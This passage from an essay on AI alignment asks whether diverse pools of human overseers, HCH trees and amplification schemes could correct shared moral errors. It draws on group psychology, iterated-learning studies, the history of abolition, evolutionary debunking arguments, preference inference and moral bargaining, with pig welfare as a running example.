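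However, the discussion did not change what people thought privately. According to the paper's highlights, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), members consented to a group judgment they did not necessarily accept themselves. They also felt less stressed after answering than people who answered alone. The students who solved the marriage puzzle in groups could solve similar puzzles alone afterwards, which suggests real understanding. The moral groups reached agreement without a comparable effect on members' own judgments, so their shift looks more like conformity than the correction of a mistake.

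It isn't clear that the groups cared more about saving lives, either. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* describes these dilemmas as ones where achieving the better outcome usually requires acting, and following a moral rule usually means doing nothing. A group that is simply more willing to act would therefore look more utilitarian.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) report a similar shift in language models. They gave moral dilemmas to six models, alone and in groups of two or three. All six became more utilitarian in groups, and the shift appeared in dilemmas about harming someone directly but not in more impersonal ones. In people, the shift may come from reduced stress, since sharing a decision could make it easier to approve of something unpleasant. That explanation is less natural for a language model, although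 the causes in models and people may well differ.

Overseers who discussed a moral question and reported only their consensus could therefore give a false impression of agreement. Asking each member for a private judgment afterwards would show whether anyone had actually changed their mind.

### How opinion turned against slavery

Williams uses past wrongs as evidence that we are probably committing others, but history also contains evidence of how societies correct such errors over long periods. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied the abolition of slavery to learn how this happens. She notes in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013) that the belief that people have a right not to be slaves became almost a worldwide consensus in the nineteenth century.

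Moral argument among the powerful seems to have done less to correct shared errors than one might expect. Anderson (2015) concludes from the history of the American abolitionist movement that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed against biases rooted in racism and social power. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule but deny that it gave slaves a claim to freedom, and so remain unconvinced by a valid argument.

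Anderson thinks moral inquiry should work more like science, with societies trying out different ways of living together, observing the results, and looking for ways to remove bias from their conclusions. Her Amherst lecture, *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), applies this to post-slavery societies, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. All of them experimented with free labour, but people disagreed about what it meant. Former owners tended to picture wage work on the same plantations, while many freed people wanted their own land. Anderson argues that the freed people's fight over these terms was critical in shaping society's understanding of freedom. More generally, she holds that societies are more likely to correct a systematic moral bias when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

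Enslaved people also did much to end slavery. Those in what is now Haiti won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s, and a large revolt in Jamaica began less than two years before the British Parliament voted for abolition in 1833.

This history counts against relying on discussion among people who all benefit from the practice in question, though it doesn't prove that argument is useless. Quakers in Pennsylvania barred their members from owning slaves in 1776, after decades of persuasion within their community. War and economic change also contributed to abolition, and we cannot separate their effects from those of protest using one historical case.

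A pool of overseers drawn from the free citizens of twenty slaveholding societies might have approved of slavery almost unanimously. Their approval would have looked like an error that nearly all humans share, even though the pool had left out the slaves, who were best placed to dispute it. A mixed pool therefore needs people from different social positions as well as different cultures, and above all people harmed by whatever it is judging. Including them doesn't guarantee that the pool will correct the error, since some former slaves went on to own slaves themselves.

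Including the people most affected in an oversight pool may also not be enough. Freed people could refuse to work on the old terms, but members of a pool can only give their opinion, which a majority can ignore. Giving the people most affected a separate vote or a veto would come closer to the pressure Anderson describes. Animals and people not yet born can't take part in any such arrangement, so others would have to speak for them, and those others might share the bias.

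### How a chain of similar people loses information

People in HCH pass answers from node to node instead of discussing them as a group. Psychologists study a simpler version of this, called iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's output and produces output for the next. Griffiths and Kalish analysed such chains mathematically in 2007, assuming that the learners were Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a degree of belief in each possible answer, called a prior, and adjusts it in proportion to how well that answer explains what the learner sees.

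In a chain where everyone has the same prior, the process goes as follows:

1. The first person holds some view and says something based on it.
2. The second person combines this with the prior and reaches a new degree of belief in each view.
3. The second person adopts one view at random according to those degrees of belief, so someone who is 60 percent convinced of a view adopts it 60 percent of the time.
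4. The second person says something based on that view to the third, and so on.

Suppose everyone in a chain of people starts out thinking a building project has a 30 percent chance of finishing late, but the first person then sees the accounts and learns that it will. Each person makes one remark to the next, either worrying or reassuring, which fits the speaker's view 80 percent of the time. A worrying remark raises the listener's belief in a delay from 30 to 63 percent, and a reassuring one lowers it to 10 percent. On average, the second person therefore puts the chance of a delay at 52 percent, the third at 37 percent and the fourth at 32 percent. Further along the chain, the average settles back at 30 percent, so what the first person knew no longer affects what people believe.

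The chain stops at 30 percent because people there hear the mix of remarks their prior leads them to expect, so on average the remarks don't change their belief. Longer messages slow the loss but don't prevent it. Each listener treats the speaker's view as fresh evidence and applies the same prior to it, so the prior counts again at every step but the original evidence only once.

The prior can even become stronger along the way. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues explain in *When extremists win* that this tends to happen if people always choose the view they find most likely, especially when they receive little information. If everyone in the example started out believing there was a 15 percent chance of delay, a worrying remark would raise this only to 41 percent. The listener would still predict that the project would finish on time, so the truth would be lost at the first step.

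If people also observe the world for themselves, the chain ends up closer to what the evidence supports. In the example, it would be enough for each person to look at the accounts.

### Stubborn members in a mixed chain

Navarro and colleagues show with four simulations and an experiment that a chain of people with different priors often does not settle on the average of those priors. The people with the strongest biases have a disproportionate influence, and the result may not match any individual's view either.

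An invented example shows why. One person in ten always answers A, whatever the previous person said. The other nine repeat the previous answer 95 percent of the time and otherwise ignore it and answer B. At each step, the answer has a 10 percent chance of being reset to A and a 4.5 percent chance of being reset to B. In the long run, the answer is A about 69 percent of the time (10 divided by 14.5), even though nine people in ten lean towards B and a majority vote on their own leanings would choose it.

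If the stubborn person is the only one who knows the truth, the chain does better than the vote. But a stubborn person who is wrong can sway the chain just as easily by never changing their answer, because the others see only answers, not reasons. In a discussion, a lone dissenter has to give reasons that the others can check.

### Arrowheads that stop improving

A chain can also stop short of the best solution even when its members can measure their success. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, had 1,000 people design arrowheads for a virtual hunt, in chains of ten. Each person briefly saw the previous person's arrowhead and rebuilt it from memory. They then had four practice hunts to try small changes and see how much food each design earned. One combination of length and width was best, and there were no local optima to get stuck on.

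Another 250 people copied arrowheads from memory without hunting. Their copies drifted towards a typical shape, which the researchers used as an estimate of what people intuitively expect an arrowhead to look like. The best design differed between four versions of the hunt. The average score was 950 in the version where the best design was closest to the intuitive shape, and 856 in the version where it was furthest away.

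The mathematical model predicts that a chain will settle at

μ + β(θ* − μ)

where μ is the intuitive design, θ* is the best one, and β is a number between 0 and 1. In the experiment, β was about one third for both length and width. When the best length differed from the intuitive one by 32.5 pixels, for example, the chains would typically move only about 11 pixels towards it. After the third person, later members of the chain brought no significant improvement.

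At each step, the pull towards the intuitive design has a strength of

λ = σ² / (σ² + δ²)

where σ² measures how blurred a person's view of the inherited design is, and δ² measures how widely people's expectations of an arrowhead vary. If the two are equal, λ is one half, and the pull alone would halve the remaining distance to the intuitive shape at each step. If people could see and remember the design perfectly, λ would be zero and this pull would disappear. More practice hunts would also help by pushing the design harder towards the best one.

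### Which of these HCH resembles

HCH has some advantages over these chains. Its nodes exchange written messages, which don't lose detail the way a remembered arrowhead does. A node usually receives answers to several sub-questions, and it can ask for reasons or ask follow-up questions. It also knows that the answers come from copies of itself, so it could in principle take into account assumptions they share.

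On mathematical questions, HCH should therefore resemble the groups that solved the marriage puzzle. If one copy finds a proof, it can pass the proof up the tree, and the copies above can check each step. This checking can correct even a mistake that the template makes on most tries.

Moral and political questions are more like the chain about the building project. A copy with a day to work can send only a summary of its thinking, and the copy above fills the gaps with its own assumptions. Every copy shares the template's assumptions, so in a tree ten levels deep the same assumptions fill the gaps at all nine handovers. Splitting questions until they are simple makes this worse, because no copy sees enough of the argument to notice that the conclusion depends mostly on a shared assumption. I expect the final answer to such a question to be close to what the template believed at the start,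 with more detailed reasons.

A mixed tree is more likely to contain someone who rejects the assumption. But if its nodes pass only their answers upward, the result may depend on who is most stubborn. The nodes should also send their reasons and any dissent, and the people above should be able to question them. This takes time, and people working on many short tasks have little to spare. Outside records would help both kinds of tree, but they don't exist for most moral questions.

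## When a difference or a consensus in values counts as an error

Calculating how much error a mixed group of overseers would correct requires a right answer to measure errors against, but people disagree about what makes an answer about values right. Without a standard, nobody can tell whether a difference between two cultures is noise, or whether a belief all cultures share is a mistake.

Suppose overseers must decide how much a pig's pain counts compared with the same pain in a human. People in one culture say 1 percent on average, people in another say 19 percent, and nobody anywhere says more than 30 percent. The average across the two cultures is 10 percent.

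### Three standards

Realists about value believe that at least some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, now or after reflection. If the true figure is 50 percent, every human is wrong, and might still be wrong after a thousand years of thought. On this view, cultures differ in how far their answers are from the truth, and averaging those answers helps when they fall on both sides of it. The average of 10 percent is exactly right if the true figure is 10, but if the true figure is 50, the average is further off than the answer of 19 percent.

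Others think the standard is what people would endorse on reflection, once they had learned the facts and resolved the conflicts among their own judgments. If everyone's answer would rise to 40 percent after they learned how pigs live, everyone's present answer is too low. But if they would remain indifferent after all further reflection, their indifference is not an error by this standard. Reflection might also leave one culture at 20 percent and the other at 60. Each would then be right by its own standard, and neither would endorse the average of 40.

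A third standard is what people value now. By this standard, someone who gives pigs no weight because he thinks they can't feel pain is making a factual mistake, but someone who knows they feel pain and doesn't care is not mistaken. On this view, cultural differences are information about what people want, and averaging people's values is a way of sharing power, which its defenders have to justify as fair rather than accurate.

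| Standard | Could a value that all humans hold be mistaken? | Should a pool average away cultural differences? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent moral facts | Yes, even after unlimited reflection | Yes, if the errors fall on both sides of the truth |
| What people would endorse on reflection | Yes, if reflection would overturn it | Only the differences that reflection would remove |
| What people value now | No, apart from factual mistakes | No |

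Williams's unnoticed moral catastrophes assume moral facts, while extrapolated volition relies on a form of reflection.

Even a realist doesn't have to move toward every opponent's view. In her doctoral thesis, *The Fragile Estate* (2013), which is about philosophical judgment in general, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan contrasts two disagreements. If you and a friend who is equally good at arithmetic work out different shares of a restaurant bill, many philosophers think you should drop your answer until you have checked it. But suppose a friend whose judgment you have always trusted turns out to believe, even after long discussion, that homosexuality is immoral. Srinivasan thinks you should conclude that his judgment on this subject is impaired, even though your only reason is that homosexuality isn't immoral. That seems right, but it doesn't give a pool of overseers a procedure for settling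 disagreements, because any member who is sure about whether pigs matter, whichever view they hold, could dismiss everyone who disagrees in the same way.

### Beliefs that evolution would have produced anyway

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) doubts that realists can explain why human moral beliefs would be true. Street starts from judgments that people make in almost every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Creatures with the opposite tendency would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they ought to kill other males' offspring, and females might not hold it against them. Street thinks people inherit crude tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, rather than finished moral judgments, and that these tendencies shape the judgments they later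 put into words.

A realist can deny that natural selection had anything to do with moral truth. In that case, Street argues, expecting our moral beliefs to be true is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. Reflection can't correct these beliefs, because people can test a moral judgment only against the facts and their other moral judgments, and selection shaped those other judgments too.

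Alternatively, a realist can claim that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who felt moved to feed their children had more surviving children, and adding that they were right to feel this way explains nothing further.

If selection would have been equally likely to produce a belief whether it was true or false, the fact that people hold it doesn't change the odds that it is true, even if all eight billion of them agree.

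The same argument doesn't discredit eyesight. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008) points out that accurate beliefs about the world usually help a creature reach its goals, whereas moral beliefs help to set the goals. An ancestor who wrongly believed that there was no lion in the grass was likely to die young, but the false belief that a pig's pain didn't matter helped an ancestor to stay well fed.

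Street finds it far-fetched that most of our moral beliefs are false, so she gives up realism instead. If moral truth depends on what people would endorse on reflection, it is unsurprising that creatures with our history get much of it right. But this view weakens the case that no human committee is enough, because if everyone remained indifferent to pigs after reflection, their indifference would no longer be an error.

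Realists have several replies. Srinivasan discusses one by David Copp. If moral truths mostly concern social harmony, and selection favoured creatures inclined towards social harmony, then our moral beliefs should be fairly reliable. Street objects that this assumes harmony is good, which is the kind of belief in question. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if a particular moral claim is true, realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma, and if it is false, they can accept the other. Either way, he concludes, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had about moral knowledge. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that selection tracked moral truth and argues that the three main objections to it fail. But the paper *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* finds problems with both of the most popular replies to Street.

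Copp's reply is also least useful for the cases that matter most here. Selection for harmony would favour concern for neighbours, who can return a kindness or start a feud. Pigs can do neither, and our ancestors rarely dealt with people a thousand miles away. Even if evolution made us reliable judges of how to treat our neighbours, that is no reason to trust our judgement about pigs or distant strangers.

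### Discounting some intuitions and keeping others

Huemer is a realist who accepts much of this evidence but draws a narrower conclusion. He would discount the moral intuitions that have a known distorting cause and build on the rest, using four rules:

1. Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, not on any single one.
2. Avoid intuitions that are peculiar to your own culture or that flatter it.
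3. Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would have helped our ancestors reproduce, especially if they clash with other intuitions.
4. Distrust intuitions that favour yourself.

Indifference to pigs looks suspicious under these rules. Huemer lists the belief that human interests count for vastly more than animal ones among the beliefs that selection would have favoured. People also have a personal stake in it, since deciding that animals matter may mean giving up a favourite food. Indifference to distant people looks suspicious too. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes dry, but few think it seriously wrong to keep one's luxuries while children starve abroad. The philosopher Peter Unger traces the difference to how conspicuous the suffering is, which hardly seems morally relevant.

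Discounting an intuition doesn't establish its opposite, though. Once the overseers set aside the feeling that pigs barely matter, they still have to use their remaining intuitions to work out how much pigs matter.

Huemer answers Street's point about reflection with the example of a detective who questions six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two give the same licence plate for the getaway car, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the plate that two of them agree on is probably right, because people who misread a plate rarely misread it the same way. Similarly, if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate and the rest were wrong in unrelated ways, the accurate ones could stand out as the largest set that fits together.

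This works for personal and cultural errors, which vary from person to person or culture to culture. It fails when everyone makes the same error, as the other four witnesses would if mud on the plate made them all read the same wrong number. Biases towards one's own family, country and species fit together well, so a search for coherence might well select them, and Huemer needs his other rules to deal with this. The rule against relying on the intuitions of one's own culture corrects roughly the same errors as a mixed pool. The rule of distrusting whatever helped our ancestors or helps ourselves can also count against a belief that every member of the pool holds.

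People can think of an evolutionary story for almost any belief. Huemer's main example of good practice is the philosopher Peter Singer, who discounts the common horror at infanticide partly because selection gave us an instinct to protect babies, and partly because babies are small, helpless and sometimes cute. Someone could explain away sympathy for piglets in the same way. People who use this method therefore need independent evidence for each distorting cause, or they will mostly discard the intuitions they already disliked.

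Huemer thinks judgments about specific cases are especially open to influence from emotion, culture and biology. He puts more trust in formal principles, such as the principle that two things alike in every non-moral respect are also alike morally. Broad principles can also mislead, because people tend to approve them after thinking only of typical cases. Asking overseers thousands of short questions about specific cases would produce many of the intuitions he trusts less and few of the principles that might correct them.

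### Whether the scepticism undermines itself

Any argument that discredits beliefs because of their origins needs a premise about what knowledge requires. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, argues that such premises have suspect origins too. One such premise is that you don't know something if you would believe it even if it were false. By this rule, you don't know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat receiving false experiences, because if you were one, you would still believe you weren't. And if you know whatever you can see follows from what you know, then you don't know that you have hands either. Srinivasan cites a 2003 study in which Westerners were more likely than South Asians to accept brain-in-a-vat arguments. If depending on culture or evolution discredits a moral belief, it should also discredit this premise. She finds a similar problem in four other versions of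 the argument. The blog post *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015) raises the same suspicion about Street, observing that people who doubt one kind of belief may find it hard to stop there.

But Srinivasan doesn't think this settles the question. A sceptic who can't consistently defend a conclusion may still be right, and may have shown that our own standards of evidence count against our beliefs. Srinivasan also mentions that Street could avoid the problem by holding that truths about evidence, like truths about value, depend on our attitudes.

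Her objection works better against a general distrust of moral belief than against Huemer's selective distrust, although she counts him among the sceptics. He needs only the modest premise that a judgment is weaker evidence when we have a specific reason to expect it regardless of the truth. Courts rely on this premise when they keep a defendant's relatives off the jury, and few people would reject it to keep their intuitions about pigs. Still, a pool of overseers that applied Huemer's rules would not be neutral, because its members would disagree about which origins of a judgment are suspect and would have to argue about that too.

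### Which kind of reflection counts

If reflection is the standard, someone has to say what it involves. Philosophers usually include full information, consistency, freedom from bias and much greater intelligence, and sometimes calm or empathy. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) worries that different versions of reflection would lead the same person to different values, and that nothing would settle which version has authority.

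Consistency requires treating like cases alike. Someone who loves dogs and eats pigs without a thought could become consistent by caring more about pigs or by caring less about dogs. A year of working on a pig farm might lead to one result and a year of dispassionate study to the other.

Asking people which kind of reflection they trust doesn't solve the problem. Someone may trust calm reasoning over sympathy, and then reason their way out of a concern for animals that they held far more firmly than any view about method. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why the view about method should take priority. He imagines choosing between the favourite world of an enormously enhanced version of himself and a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies seem a fairly safe choice, because he can see their appeal for himself. He concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an idealized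 self, and must partly create themselves now.

HCH, a mixed tree and extrapolated volition are all idealizations of this kind, and they may give different answers about pigs, as might the simulated people whom Wei Dai would put in charge of an AI. Christiano defends such schemes by arguing that idealized people can choose any experience they think would improve their views. A commenter noted that they might refuse an informative experience if it were painful. For example, people in a comfortable simulation might never choose to visit a slaughterhouse.

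Under a cautious rule, a shared value would count as mistaken only if people would reject it under a wide range of reasonable idealizations. Indifference to pigs that comes from not knowing how they live would count as mistaken, since nearly every idealization gives people more information. Indifference that remains under half of the idealizations would be neither clearly mistaken nor clearly sound.

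### Bias or preference?

An observer can't establish even people's present values just by watching what they do, because behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, with all the person's biases built in. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

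Suppose Ana always buys ordinary bacon and never the slightly dearer kind from pigs that suffered less. At least four explanations fit:

| Value of ordinary bacon to Ana | Value of the kinder kind | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more |
| −1 | 0 | Takes what she values less |
| 0 | 0 | Takes ordinary bacon whatever she values |
| 0 | 1 | Overlooks suffering she can't see |

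All four predict the same purchases. If Ana sees a film about pig farms and changes brands, the film may have removed a bias or given her a new preference. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which reward function is hers, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Ana must contain enough information to work out her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the first three rows of the table. So no explanation can be much simpler than those three. Reversing the sign of both her values and her way of choosing also adds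 almost no code, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether she likes or hates what she buys. A realistic account has to specify her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways her more when she buys chocolate than wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes the realistic account longer than the absurd ones.

An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree that someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

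The cross-cultural experiments therefore have a limit that larger samples cannot remove. Researchers could find that people in every country neglect pigs and still not know whether this is a universal bias or a universal preference. A mixed pool of overseers would expose assumptions that differ between cultures, but the overseers would see an assumption they all share as a plain observation about Ana.

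### Judging the reasoning and being served by it

Christiano gives humans two jobs in iterated amplification, and separating them clears up much of the confusion about whose values a pool should correct. Humans train the system to reason well and to accept correction, because nobody can yet write down exactly what that means. Humans are also the users, and the finished system should help them get what they really want. Christiano compares the trainer to a Google engineer and the user to a visitor to Google's website. He writes that highly trained supervisors can do the engineer's job but can't replace the user.

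A mixed pool of trainers suits the training job because it involves questions whose answers don't depend on the trainer's culture, such as whether a conclusion follows from the evidence or whether the system ignored an instruction. Trainers' differences on such questions are mostly noise, and voting removes much of it.

For the user's job, the same pool of trainers can do harm. Suppose Alice asks for help with her will and wants to leave half her money to famine relief abroad, while the average trainer would leave 2 percent. If the trainers rewarded plans that seemed sensible to them, the system would learn to steer Alice towards her relatives and a local hospital. Adding trainers from more cultures would make this pressure more consistent but no more legitimate. Christiano's suggestions for improving users' values leave the choice with the user, and include AI systems that are better at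 helping people clarify what they want and default settings that protect them from manipulation.

The two jobs overlap. Trainers who judge whether advice is helpful bring in their own values, and a user's wishes may harm someone else. If Alice wants the cheapest way to run a pig farm, serving her faithfully doesn't protect the pigs. An AI system that acts for a whole country has millions of users who want different things from it.

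### Bargaining instead of averaging

One way to deal with such differences is to let people trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought consider a future in which people's moral views converge only partly. In their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they ask how far groups with very different moral views could still get through compromise and trade.

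An invented example shows the advantage over averaging. A country has to split its aid budget between home and abroad and decide how many of its pig farms must follow strict welfare rules. Sixty percent of citizens are localists, who give 10 points on their own scale to keeping all the aid at home and 2 to leaving all the farms unregulated. The other 40 percent are animal advocates, who give 10 points on theirs to regulating every farm and 2 to sending all the aid abroad. Partial outcomes get proportionally fewer points.

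| Method | Aid kept at home | Farms regulated | Localists' score | Advocates' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each issue | 100% | 0% | 12 | 0 |
| Averaging on each issue | 60% | 40% | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Trade | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |

Both groups prefer the trade to the average, because each gives up what it cares about less. Nobody has to decide which group is right, or compare one group's points with the other's. A realist can also see some merit in the trade, since a minority that is right about pigs gets its way on pigs instead of having its view averaged with the majority's.

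Whether the localists have a reason to bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the alternative is averaging, they gain by trading. If it is a majority vote, they already have 12 points and no reason to talk, so the advocates would need a veto or something else to offer. Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who learns how much the advocates care could plan a crueller farm in order to be paid not to build it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such threats could wipe out the gains from trade.

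The pigs and the hungry people abroad take no part in these talks. In the trade above, the pigs do well because 40 percent of citizens care about them, while the people abroad lose all their aid because nobody cares about them enough to refuse the deal. If all humans were indifferent to pigs, nobody would bargain for them either.
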